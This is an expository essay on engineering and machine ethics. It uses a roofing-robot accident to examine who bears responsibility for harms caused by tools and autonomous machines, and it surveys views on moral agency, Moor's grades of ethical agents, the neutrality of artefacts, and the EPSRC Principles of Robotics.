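# Tools, moral agents and autonomous machines: what engineers and users owe

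## Tools, moral agents and autonomous systems: the terms of the question

Engineering ethics studies what the people who design, sell and use technical artefacts owe to everyone those artefacts affect. A technical artefact is any object that people make to serve a purpose, from a hammer to a robot. Machine ethics, a younger field, studies how machines should behave morally and how engineers could build them to do so. The two fields overlap in the study of autonomous systems, which are machines that select at least some of their important actions without a person's direct control. Someone who swings a hammer is responsible for where it lands, but no one directly controls an autonomous machine when it takes such an action, and it is not obvious that the machine itself could be responsible for anything.

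One accident, varied a little, brings out the differences. A tile slides off a roof and injures a passer-by.

In the first version, a roofer carelessly swings a sound hammer and knocks a loose tile off the roof, injuring a passer-by. The manufacturer owed its customers and the people near them a hammer fit for hammering, and it supplied one. The roofer is responsible for the injury because he owed passers-by some attention to what was loose and who was below. Suppose instead that he takes every care, but the hammer's head flies off the handle and knocks the tile down. Then we need to ask how the manufacturer fixed the head and whether it tested the joint. The roofer's conduct may also matter if he had felt the head wobble that morning and carried on.

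In the second version, a householder hires a roofing firm, and the firm sends a roofer who knows what a safety net is for but decides to leave his in the van, because putting it up would take half the morning. The householder owes some care in choosing the firm, and the firm owes its roofer a net and the time to use it, but the roofer also has duties of his own.

In the third version, the firm sends a robot. Its manufacturer designed it to adjust its methods to each roof, and after two days on this one it has started stacking tiles close to the gutter, which saves it trips up and down the slope. No engineer programmed that step and nobody on site asked for it. A tile slides off the stack. The manufacturer owed thorough testing, and perhaps limits on what the robot could change about its own work. The firm owed a barrier on the pavement and someone to check the roof from time to time. It is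 much less clear whether the robot owed the passer-by anything, as the roofer did. It is also unclear who is responsible if the manufacturer and the firm both took every reasonable precaution.

### Who answers for a harm

The usual analysis of such accidents involves a user, a tool and a victim. John Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, describes this as the most common scheme in the ethics of technology. When a person causes harm with a tool, we blame the person and not the tool. If a robot is simply a tool, praise and blame belong entirely to its users and designers. The scheme still works for machines that people steer from a distance, such as the Mars rovers or the Predator drone, because the operator makes the major decisions. If a worker had driven the roofing robot with a joystick, it too would have been simply a tool.

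Sullins nevertheless finds the scheme too simple and offers the guide dog as a counterexample. People have bred and trained dogs for their own purposes for thousands of years, so a guide dog is in a loose sense a technology, yet we praise the dog as well as its trainer. He concedes that no robot has the mental capacities of a guide dog, but he thinks some robots already resemble the dog more than the hammer. The example supports shared credit better than shared blame, because if the dog led its owner into traffic, most people would retrain the dog and blame only the trainer.

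Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame, control and knowledge, each necessary and together sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), a person meets the control condition if she had an adequate degree of control or freedom in acting, and the knowledge condition if her state of mind was such that others can properly hold her to account for the action and its consequences. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds this pair of conditions at the core of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work and traces it back at least to Aristotle.

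*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay on criminal law, uses the example of a visitor who knocks over his host's Ming vase. If a child ran down the hall and shoved him into it, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind a door he opened, he did not know it was there and nobody could have expected him to. In both cases he helped cause the breakage but is not to blame. Ignorance would not excuse him, however, if he could have seen the vase but was not looking.

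The roofer with the sound hammer meets both conditions. The roofer whose hammer came apart controlled his swing but did not know about the defect, unless he had felt the wobble. In the robot case, the manufacturer and the firm both knew in general that the machine would change its methods, but neither knew specifically that it would pile tiles by the gutter. It is hard to say how specific a danger must be before failing to foresee it excuses anyone, even in cases that don't involve robots.

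The word "responsible" also covers several relations. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, draws on Hart's classification to separate causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) uses the same four. With legal responsibility narrowed to the duty to pay and moral responsibility narrowed to blame, the four apply to the roof as follows.

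| Kind of responsibility | Meaning | The roofer without a net | The robot that stacked tiles by the gutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being a cause of the harm | The roofer | The robot, and the people who built it and set it to work |
| Role | Having the tasks and duties of a position | The roofer must lay tiles and protect people below; the firm must equip him | The robot has the task of laying tiles; the duties to passers-by rest with people |
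| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame, given control and knowledge | The roofer, and the firm as well if it rushed him | Whoever could have foreseen and prevented the stacking, if anyone could |
| Liability to pay | Owing compensation in law | Possibly the firm, even if it did nothing wrong | The firm or the manufacturer, depending on the law |

The robot's column follows *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, which holds that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, so they can have tasks but no duties. Anyone who believes that some machines are moral agents would fill it in differently.

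A person can be liable to pay even when none of the above applies to them. *What's my role?* points out that someone can be vicariously responsible, that is, responsible for what somebody else did, without having causally contributed to it. The head of the roofing firm may have been at her desk all day and still have to pay for the injury. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* lists causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, which fits her case only if the roofer's causing the injury counts as her causing it.

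Blame also comes at the end of a process. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* imagines a person who comes home to a damaged car and a neighbour who admits to having driven into it. She would expect an explanation before she blamed him. Perhaps he swerved to avoid a small boy, which would justify what he did, or perhaps his steering failed although he had looked after the car, which would excuse him. Swerving to avoid a snail would neither justify nor excuse it. The essay calls the first stage answerability and the second liability, by which it means liability to blame or conviction, not to pay for repairs. It argues that in ordinary morality people owe an explanation even for harms they caused through no fault of their own. If so, the injured passer-by can ask the roofing firm to explain what happened, even if nobody turns out to be at fault. The robot might supply a log of its movements as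 evidence, but it is doubtful that this amounts to answering for the injury.

### Moral agents and moral patients

The hired roofer can do wrong in a way that his hammer cannot, and the standard explanation is that he is a moral agent. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, finds no agreed definition of the term, but draws three features from the existing definitions and calls them the standard conception. A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong. Others expect it to keep to moral standards. It is also morally responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences.

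The first feature depends on the difference between actions and mere behaviour. When John drinks milk because he fears he is dehydrating and believes milk will quench his thirst, his drinking is an action because his fear and belief explain it. Blinking because sand has got into his eye is mere behaviour, since a physical cause explains it. A moral agent's actions come from states of mind guided by moral considerations. For example, someone who finds a wallet thinks about what to do, judges that the police should have it, forms the intention to hand it in, and does so.

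The expectation in the second feature is a demand, not a prediction. When people expect the roofer to put up the net, they mean that he ought to, however often roofers skip it. On Brey's account, the third feature follows from the other two: we hold people responsible because they can act morally and because we demand that they do. Arguments about whether a machine is responsible therefore tend to become arguments about whether it can really reason about right and wrong, and whether it makes sense to demand anything of it.

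Brey concludes that only rational adults satisfy this conception of moral agency. It excludes young children, animals, inanimate objects and adults who cannot tell right from wrong. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, prefers a continuum from amoral agents, which merely cause things, to fully autonomous moral agents. He observes that society already recognises points in between. Children, for example, cannot sign contracts or buy tobacco, and they bear only part of the responsibility for what they do. A continuum allows for a machine between a tool and a full moral agent, but it does not show that any such machine exists.

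A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, because what happens to it matters for its own sake. An infant who pushes a flowerpot off a balcony onto someone's head has caused an injury but done nothing wrong, while a roofer who carelessly drops a tile on the infant has wronged it. Most people would say that a dog, like an infant, can be wronged but cannot do wrong, which is why cruelty to dogs is a wrong but a dog's bite is not a crime. The roofer is both an agent and a patient, and a hammer is neither. Moral status is the general term for whether a thing counts morally as an agent, a patient, both or neither. Usage varies, though. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "moral status" to mean being a patient, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses "patient" for any person, group or thing that an action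 affects.

### Autonomy in the engineer's sense

In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on her own authentic thoughts and motivations and can control her behaviour. Computer scientists usually use the word in a less demanding sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on computing describes autonomy as a system's ability to perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for extended periods without human involvement. Sullins also uses the engineering sense, in which an autonomous robot makes at least some of the major decisions about its actions using its own programming, and no other agent directly controls it. This definition does not imply that the robot has free will, and Sullins doubts that even human beings have such radical autonomy.

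Autonomy of this sort comes in degrees. A tile-lifter that a worker steers by remote control has next to none. A machine that lays tiles in a fixed pattern needs no steering but decides very little. One that picks its own route across the roof decides somewhat more, about as much as a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot in the example has more autonomy still, because it changes its method based on what has worked. A single machine's autonomy can also vary during a day's work, since it is only a remote-controlled tool while a worker has taken over the controls.

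Sullins adds effective autonomy, a measure of how adept a machine is at achieving its goals without direction. The more of it a machine has, the more agency he is willing to ascribe to it. But he notes that bacteria, ecosystems and computer viruses also act without direction, and he does not think this makes them responsible moral agents. Independence and sensitivity to moral considerations vary separately. An autopilot, for example, can fly an aircraft for hours but cannot weigh one person's interests against another's.

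### Moor's four grades

The most widely used scale for that second dimension comes from the philosopher James Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he counts both software and physical machines as "robots" and sorts them by the part ethics plays in what they do.

Ethical-impact agents are those whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner to be on time. So do the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. The consequences can also be bad, and the same device can have good consequences at first and bad ones later. Moor imagines a date-comparing program that works properly until 2000, then starts misleading people because it stores only the last two digits of each year.

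Implicit ethical agents are machines with ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground or another plane is too near. Cash machines check that funds are available and pay out the right amount. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue. Machines can also have built-in vices, as when a virus configures a computer to send spam.

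Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, process it and work out what should be done, even when principles conflict. Moor illustrates them with the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. In Moor's phrase, such machines act from ethics and not merely according to ethics. He suggests using them, for example, to decide whom to help first after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina.

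Like explicit ethical agents, full ethical agents make ethical judgements and often justify them, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal human adults are the prime example.

A roofing robot could sit at several points on this scale. Any such robot has an ethical impact, since it can drop things on people. If its designers made it stop whenever a sensor detects someone below, it is an implicit ethical agent. It would be an explicit ethical agent if it could weigh the risk to people on the pavement against the harm to the family indoors if the roof is left open with a storm coming. The roofer who left his net in the van is a full ethical agent, and on Brey's standard conception he is the only moral agent here. Moor's use of "agent" is broad enough to include a watch, but it should not be taken to imply that a watch could be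 at fault.

The steps are also very unequal. The roboticist Alan Winfield describes the move from impact to implicit agents as relatively small and the next as much bigger, with a "huge gulf" before full ethical agents. Asaro describes robots within that gulf that learn new ethical lessons or even develop their own ethical systems, but he would still not call them fully autonomous moral agents.

When Moor wrote, explicit ethical agents belonged to science fiction. Large language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned in data, now produce moral judgements on request and give reasons for them. This complicates Moor's proposed test of a robot's ethical competence, which was to ask it to justify its decisions and compare its justifications with those of good human decision-makers. A language model might pass in some areas. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues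 that such outputs show no agency because the model does not own them as commitments, reasons do not guide them, and the random element in generating text is not choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also denies current models moral competence in the strong sense, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, but treats their ability to handle morally relevant information as a separate question. These arguments clearly keep language models out of Moor's top grade. Whether they also rule them out as explicit ethical agents, the grade below, depends on what "acting from ethics" requires, which Moor does not define precisely. He thinks it is enough for a machine to receive the necessary information and process it acceptably, just as a chess program can play well without being conscious.

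### Three questions about ethics and machines

Asaro distinguishes three senses of "robot ethics": the ethics built into machines, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. For the roofing robot, the first concerns whether it should stop work when someone walks beneath it, and what it should do when stopping also has drawbacks. The second concerns whether the manufacturer may sell it without a downward-facing sensor, and whether the firm may run it above an open pavement. The third concerns whether anyone could wrong the robot by scrapping it.

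An answer to one of these questions need not settle the others. An engineer can build a rule for protecting pedestrians into a machine, much as a lift has a weight limit, while believing that the machine owes pedestrians nothing. Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* proposes the name "paraethics" for making a robot's behaviour approximate acceptable human behaviour even if robots never become full members of the moral community. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a simpler distinction between AI systems as objects, which people make and use, and AI systems as subjects, for which ethics would be their own concern.

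Asaro wants a single framework for all three questions because he sees each as a matter of how to distribute responsibility within a socio-technical system, meaning the people and machines that together get a job done. He puts preventing harm first and resolving the moral status of robots second. He worries that if people call robots moral agents too early, they will use the label to avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. Because this worry is about consequences, it does not show that robots could never be moral agents, but it is a reason to ask who is relieved of a duty whenever someone shifts it onto a machine.

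Philosophers disagree about whether even ordinary tools such as hammers are morally neutral, and they disagree more deeply about robots. Some hold that every machine is a tool and only people are responsible, while Sullins and others hold that some machines are moral agents without being persons. Advocates of machine ethics want engineers to build moral judgement into machines, which their critics think is unwise or impossible. Another question is what people would owe to a machine that was a full moral agent or could suffer. The practical disputes begin with cases such as a robot on a roof injuring a passer-by. They concern whether autonomous systems leave harms for which nobody is responsible, whether a human supervisor can bear the responsibility, how law and professional codes should treat products, agents and persons, and whether anyone may use such a machine before the rules for it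 exist.

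## Are ordinary tools morally neutral?

The value-neutrality thesis holds that what people do with artefacts can be morally good or bad, but the artefacts themselves are neither. This is one explanation of why hardly anyone blames the hammer when a roofer carelessly knocks a tile onto a passer-by. Noam Chomsky reportedly illustrated the thesis with a hammer, which can help to build a house or crush someone's skull. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the remark and observes that people often treat the thesis as obvious and seldom argue for it.

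### Pitt's case for neutrality

An exception is Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”*, who defines a value as the endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, set out his reasoning before criticising it. Pitt argues that building anything involves many people and decisions, that each decision reflects some value, and that users then bring values of their own. The football stadium at his university, Virginia Tech, brings the university prestige and gives its players hope of a professional career, but some people think it has no place at an educational institution. Pitt thinks it would be arbitrary to pick one of these as the value that the stadium embodies. He makes the same point about the F-16 fighter jet, a weapon that people also admire for its engineering and looks.

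Pitt also asks where in an artefact a value could be. According to a well-known story, Robert Moses, who chaired the park commission on Long Island, planned roads and bridges that would obstruct buses, to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Pitt is willing to suppose that Moses intended this. But he argues that the racism was in Moses and not in the bridges, because anyone who inspects them will find only bricks and stone, and nobody can point to a racist line on a drawing.

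Pitt also suspects that people who find bad values in objects are looking for an excuse, because when something goes wrong we can always find a person responsible.

Pitt's conclusion is more cautious than his title. He mainly argues that even if artefacts do contain values, each contains so many that we learn nothing significant by saying so. This is a weaker form of the thesis than the claim that artefacts contain no values at all.

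There is also an older argument for leaving artefacts out of moral judgement. Kroes and Verbeek explain in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014) that traditional ethics evaluates only agents and their acts, so calling a speed bump good or a gun bad is a category mistake, like calling a number heavy. They point out that this also counts against the word "neutral". If a hammer is not something that can be morally good or bad, it is not morally neutral either.

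### Function and intention

Heyndels thinks Pitt fails to find values in bridges because he describes them as mere physical objects. An artefact also has a function that its makers intended. A chemist could list every physical property of a hammer without mentioning that it is for driving nails, but that list alone would not explain what is wrong with a hammer whose head flies off. Yet engineers describe functions every day, and biologists investigate what hearts are for. Someone can similarly discover that the spikes on a city bench are there to stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and so learn something about the values behind the bench without having to measure them.

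Pitt's definition of value is also a problem. Heyndels points out that fairness is something people endorse, not the act of endorsing it. Costa and Andrade add that if values are motives, and only people have motives, then no artefact could contain a value. Pitt said he did not want to win by definition, but it is hard to see how he avoids doing so.

Costa and Andrade answer the argument from too many values by distinguishing an artefact's function from its uses. Someone can throw a chair at an enemy, but the chair is still for sitting on. Similarly, the hopes of everyone who worked on a stadium don't change what the stadium is for. Their starkest example is the Nazi gas chamber. Its designers meant it to kill people efficiently and in secret, so nobody can describe it as a harmless building that its operators misused.

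This example refutes the claim that only users are to blame, but not the claim that only people are, since a defender of neutrality can condemn the designers as strongly as anyone. Discussions of neutrality often conflate the two claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the philosophy of technology, for instance, describes the neutrality thesis as the view that users can put a neutral instrument to good or bad use, which leaves out designers. The entry describes the thesis as hard to maintain because an artefact's function suits it to some goals much better than others. However, Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, still describe the moral status of technology as contested.

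### Winner's bridges and Latour's speed bump

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that technologies can embody power and authority. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, this can happen in two ways. Some technologies fit only certain social arrangements. Railways, for example, seem to require an authoritative management structure. Others, most famously Robert Moses's bridges, are political because of how somebody designed them.

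Historians have disputed the bridge story. Heyndels replies that it can serve its purpose even if it is false, because the neutrality thesis says that artefacts cannot embody values, and a merely possible counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility. The logic is fair, but it doesn't tell us how often politics actually works through built structures. The story does show why looking only at users is a mistake, since a bus driver who turns back at a low bridge has not misused it.

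The French sociologist Bruno Latour goes further and counts artefacts among the agents of morality. Brey explains Latour's view with the example of a residential street where drivers ought to slow down. They might do so because a police officer waves them down, because they read a sign, or because a speed bump forces them to. Latour holds that the officer and the bump carry the same "program of action", here the rule that cars go no faster than 30 miles an hour. He calls such artefacts the "missing masses" of morality.

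His other example is a car that flashes a light until the driver fastens the seat belt. Asked what makes him behave well, Latour answers, "I, plus the car, plus the dozens of patented engineers, plus the police". He thinks neither the car nor the driver acts alone. On his account, actions belong to networks of people and things, and when we attribute an action to one member, we are only choosing which part of the network to focus on.

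Comparing a speed bump to an officer is instructive, but only the officer can see an ambulance coming and wave it through. As Brey says, people can argue with an officer or appeal to her judgement, whereas they can only build, alter or remove a speed bump.

### Verbeek's argument and its critics

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek rejects Latour's equal treatment of people and things but keeps the idea that the two share moral agency. According to Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018), in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, he opposes the assumption that artefacts are passive instruments whose moral relevance depends entirely on human beings. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, assemble his argument from several of his works. Verbeek does not present it in this form himself.

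1. Artefacts actively help to shape how people perceive, act and live.
2. Humans and technologies no longer exist separately.
3. Technologies have an intentionality.
4. Therefore, moral agency is distributed over both humans and artefacts.

Verbeek supports the claim about shaping with cases in which technology changes what people see or do. A thermal camera reveals heat escaping from a house but hides the colour of the front door. Designers meant revolving doors to keep out the wind, but the doors also kept out people in wheelchairs. Peterson and Spahn accept that artefacts have such effects but object to the word "actively". They say the door is passive and the active party is whoever decided to make or sell it. This is partly a disagreement about a word, and revolving doors could still shut out wheelchair users without anyone deciding to do so.

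Taken literally, the claim that humans and technologies don't exist separately is false, because a solar-powered satellite would survive for decades if all humans vanished. Perhaps the claim means that technology depends on human knowledge, which would disappear with us. But our knowledge of the weather and Saturn would disappear too, and no one concludes that we are inseparable from Saturn. Verbeek's more promising evidence is the ultrasound scan, which influences what people take a foetus to be by presenting it as a possible patient and as a person. Peterson and Spahn reply that this explains where beliefs come from, not whether they are true. The Pope also influences many people's moral beliefs, but he exists separately from those people.

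Peterson and Spahn find the claim about intentionality the least plausible. In an example Verbeek takes from the philosopher Don Ihde, a fountain pen's slowness encourages a writer to think a sentence through, while a word processor makes it easy to change the words afterwards. Verbeek treats this tendency to promote a particular use as a kind of intentionality. But a man-made path through an Alpine valley also promotes a particular use without intending anything. Brey makes the point more precisely with a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A speed bump has derived intentionality, meaning that it is directed at cars because its designers' intentions were. It has no beliefs or desires, so only the traffic planners wanted the driver to slow down.

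In *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology* (2014), Verbeek replies that his critics have misread him. He claims that technologies are involved in moral agency, not that they are moral agents themselves. Asking whether a speed bump has its own freedom or intentions assumes that people and things belong to separate realms, which he rejects. He thinks that intentionality and freedom arise from the interactions between people and artefacts, and that similar arguments apply to the capacity for moral reasoning. He therefore argues that philosophers should rethink what moral agency is instead of asking whether artefacts meet the old definition.

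This shows that Verbeek does not hold bombs morally responsible, and Peterson and Spahn themselves quote him as writing in 2005 that things "cannot be held responsible for what they do". But they also deny that an artefact can be *part* of a moral agent, and he does not answer that objection simply by restating his claim as one about involvement. It is also not clear that we need a new concept of agency to say that scans change what parents believe or that speed bumps change how people drive.

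Brey also thinks that if the new concept of "moral agent" covered screwdrivers and speed bumps, the term would no longer distinguish those who can deliberate about what they do and answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry makes the related point that "moral agency" is sometimes used as shorthand for moral relevance, which artefacts can have without being moral agents.

### Positions in between

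Suppose a council builds a speed bump outside a school. The bump slows cars, as the council intended, but it also delays ambulances, which the council did not intend. A pothole further along the street slows cars just as well. Several philosophers have tried to attribute more moral significance to such a bump than Pitt would, without treating it as an agent.

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, as quoted by Peterson and Spahn, define an action scheme as the set of actions available to a person or group in a situation, each with its own degree of attractiveness. Mobile phones added new actions. A traveller who can easily ring her family from a remote place has a reason to do so, and perhaps a duty, that nobody had when it was impossible. A speed bump makes speeding less attractive because it may damage the car's suspension, but a driver can still speed. Illies and Meijers conclude that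 artefacts are morally relevant but not responsible for anything. They also think that we have a first-order responsibility to act rightly and a second-order responsibility to make sure there are good actions to choose from.

Illies and Meijers hold that one situation is better than another if people in it can do something good that they could not do in the other. Peterson and Spahn object to judging whole situations this way. Suppose the Nazis had possessed a much less cruel gas and never used it. By this principle, having the unused gas would have improved the situation, which Peterson and Spahn find implausible. A source of clean energy that we knew nobody would ever use would not improve anything either. They also suspect a category mistake, since a set of actions need not be good just because some of the actions in it are, as a set of green books is not itself green. The theory also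 does not explain what is special about technology, because a new volcanic island changes a sailor's options just as a new yacht does.

The examples of the gas and the energy source work because, by stipulation, nobody will ever take the new option. Engineers can almost never know that, and an option that people may well take is worth providing. The objection therefore weakens the general principle more than the advice based on it. The speed bump raises a different difficulty. Drivers could already slow down, so it gives them no new good option. If it improves their action scheme, it does so by making a bad option less attractive.

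Peterson and Spahn defend the weak neutrality thesis, which holds that artefacts are never moral agents and never responsible for their effects, but can affect whether an action is right or wrong. In their example, a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase. If it contains an atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, no one is hurt. Anyone who gives consequences some weight will judge the two acts differently, so the strong neutrality thesis, which holds that artefacts never affect the evaluation of an action, must be false.

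This is a small concession. A boulder balanced above a road can also make it wrong to push something, and Pitt could accept the suitcase example without agreeing that suitcases contain values. Peterson and Spahn grant artefacts at most instrumental value, or value as a means to something else.

In *Can technology embody values?* (2014), Kroes and van de Poel defend the bolder claim that artefacts can embody moral values. Klenk sets out their definition in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2020). An artefact embodies a value if the properties its designers gave it can promote that value, and can do so because the designers gave it those properties for that purpose. A dyke embodies safety if engineers designed it to protect people from floods and it can do so. The speed bump also embodies safety, but one made of foam too soft for drivers to notice would not, even if the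 council sincerely meant it to make the road safer.

On this definition, the bump does not embody disregard for patients, because nobody designed it to delay ambulances. That seems right about the council, but the definition may lead a designer to overlook the ambulances. Klenk also objects that if values depend on designers' intentions, those values are hard to know and cannot change with circumstances. He proposes looking instead at affordances, the actions that an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. Heyndels keeps the emphasis on functions but includes harmful ones that nobody intended. This matters for technology such as facial recognition software, which Costa and Andrade report has performed better on white people than on Black and Hispanic people. They think that many such biases come from the society around the programmers, not directly from the programmers.

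Brey describes tools as moral factors rather than as things that embody values. A moral factor is anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. It is positive or negative relative to some principle, and either intentional or accidental. Relative to safe driving, a speed bump is a positive, intentional factor, while oil that someone deliberately spills on the road is a negative, intentional one. Relative to getting patients to hospital quickly, the speed bump is a negative, accidental factor. People are moral factors too, but only people bear responsibility.

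The pothole is a useful test, because it slows cars without anyone having designed it.

| View | What the speed bump is | Does the pothole differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | Material that people shaped for reasons of their own | Only in that nobody decided to make it |
| Latour | An agent that carries a rule about speed | Yes, because nobody put a rule into it |
| Verbeek | Part of what shapes the driver's agency | It is not a technology, though it affects driving in a similar way |
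| Illies and Meijers | Something that makes speeding less attractive | Not in its effect on drivers' options |
| Peterson and Spahn | A thing whose presence can affect whether an act is right | No |
| Kroes and van de Poel | A thing that embodies safety | Yes, because nobody designed it for safety |
| Brey | A positive, intentional moral factor | It is a moral factor too, but an accidental one |

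### What the hammer's designer owes

A hammer with a loose head is bad in the sense that it cannot do its job safely, not in a moral sense. Moral criticism belongs to the manufacturer that sold it. Pitt can agree with this, because designing, testing and selling are things that people do. Peterson and Spahn could add that the loose head also affects the roofer's act. It is wrong to swing such a hammer above a busy pavement, even if ignorance excuses him. If Kroes and van de Poel are right, the manufacturer cannot claim to have built safety into the hammer merely because it meant to.

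Responsibility is harder to assign when people misuse a tool. Heyndels warns that developers can use the neutrality thesis to escape responsibility for what their products do, while Pitt suspects his opponents of blaming objects to excuse themselves. Both may be right, since a user can blame the tool and a manufacturer can blame the user. Any hammer that can drive nails can also injure someone, so its designer can do little to prevent assaults. But people also strike one hammer with another to free a stuck claw, and hardened steel can chip and send a splinter into someone's eye. A designer who knows this should consider bevelling the edge of the face to make chipping less likely. This duty arises from what she knows about her customers, and Pitt's argument does not remove it.

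The manufacturer also has reason enough to warn the buyer, whether or not steel can embody a value, because it knows how hardened steel behaves and the buyer may not. In Illies and Meijers's terms, the warning makes wearing goggles a more attractive option. But a label is cheaper than a new design, so a manufacturer may be tempted to print one when it ought to have changed the hammer. The moral point does not depend on the tests courts use to decide whether a product is defective.

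A warning on a hammer's handle doesn't protect a passer-by, who never chose to walk beneath it. The designer could add a hole for a tether to stop a dropped hammer from reaching the pavement. If she leaves it out to save a few pence, Pitt can criticise her decision like any other. But the slogan that tools are good or bad only in their use gives her no reason to consider the people below. A careful roofer can drop a hammer without misusing it, just as a revolving door keeps out a wheelchair user even when everyone else uses it properly. The concepts of affordances and moral factors are more helpful here because they direct attention to everyone affected by ordinary use. Brey would have the designer consider the tether together with the net, the barrier on the pavement and the crew's habits.

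At least one disagreement about her duties remains. Suppose the manufacturer sells the tether separately and knows that most roofers will leave it in the van. According to Illies and Meijers, the manufacturer has still improved matters by making safer work possible. Peterson and Spahn agree that creating good options is praiseworthy, but only as a means of getting people to take them. A tether left in the van protects nobody, so by their standard the manufacturer should look for a design that roofers will use.

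## The view that every machine is a tool and only people are responsible

A hammer's manufacturer owes something to the people on the pavement below as well as to the roofer who buys the hammer. Some engineers and philosophers think the same is true of a roofing robot's manufacturer. They hold that every machine is a tool, however independently it works, and that only people can be responsible for what it does.

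Holding the manufacturer responsible is fair, even though nobody told the robot to stack tiles by the gutter, because the manufacturer chose to build a robot that could work out such things for itself. It could have sold one that laid tiles in a fixed pattern and stopped whenever the pattern didn't fit. Instead it sold one that adapts, knowing that such a machine would sometimes do things its designers had not expected. It therefore owes more precautions than the manufacturer of a fixed-pattern machine would. Autonomy adds to people's duties without removing any, just as a man who lets his dog off the lead is still responsible for the dog.

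### The EPSRC Principles of Robotics

An influential statement of the view came out of a meeting held in September 2010 by two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the five rules that the participants drew up and put online in 2011. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the organisers feared the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The organisers had not asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time.

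The group began from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves. It thought the laws unworkable because no robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm. But its main complaint was that the laws address robots as if they were people. The group instead wrote rules for the people who design, sell and use robots.

1. *Robots are multi-use tools.* Designers should not make robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. Someone could misuse almost any robot, as he could misuse a bread knife, so the rule concerns what the designer makes it for. Bryson says that most participants had pacifist leanings, but armies already used robots as weapons, and the group feared that opening with a rule everyone knew to be false would cost the document its influence.
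2. *Humans, not robots, are responsible agents.* Designers should make robots that comply with existing law and rights, including privacy. A robot that looks after a frail patient could usefully send data to the hospital day and night, but the patient also has a right to privacy and a right to refuse treatment. The designer might therefore limit how long anyone keeps the data, or fit an off-switch.
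3. *Robots are products.* Designers should follow processes that assure safety and security, as makers of toys and household appliances already do, and should protect robots against hackers. The group also decided that nobody should arm a robot to defend itself against thieves, for example with a built-in taser.
4. *Robots are manufactured artefacts.* Designers should not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users. A lonely man who has grown fond of a robot pet might pay for whatever its manufacturer says it needs. He should be able to find out what it really is.
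5. *It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.* Britain registers the keepers of cars but not the owners of cats, and the group thought robots should be treated like cars. A manufacturer could supply each robot with a searchable licence that names the manufacturer and the owner. The two might still share liability if a design fault and the owner's modifications together caused an accident.

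Bryson explains that the first three principles correct Asimov's three laws. Asimov's first law forbids robots to kill, while the first principle forbids people to make robots for killing. His second law requires robots to obey orders, while the second principle requires people to keep their robots within the law. His third law requires robots to protect themselves. Bryson thinks robots have no selves to protect, so the third principle instead protects people from badly made robots.

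Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, agrees with the general direction of the principles but objects that they mix law with ethics. The law already requires manufacturers to make the robots they sell safe, and a designer who reads this as an ethical recommendation may wrongly think it is optional. Müller also objects to the phrase "as far as is practicable" in the second principle, because having obeyed the law as far as was practicable is not normally a defence. Bryson would probably not mind the overlap with existing law, since she thinks a robot's manufacturer has exactly as much responsibility as the manufacturer of a car or a power tool, and that existing law should be adequate for robots too.

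### Bryson's case for owning robots

Bryson (2010) had already made a philosophical case for this in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, not owned people. She makes four claims: servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, a robot can be a servant without being a person, it is right for people to own robots, and it would be wrong to let people think that their robots are persons.

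Her main reason is that people determine what robots are, either directly, by specifying a robot's intelligence, or indirectly, by specifying how the robot acquires it. She therefore assigns fault as she would for any other tool. The operator is normally at fault for the damage, but if the manufacturer built the tool badly, the manufacturer may be at fault and the operator can sue. She sees no more reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous gun than from a dishwasher, since being more dangerous does not make the gun a moral agent.

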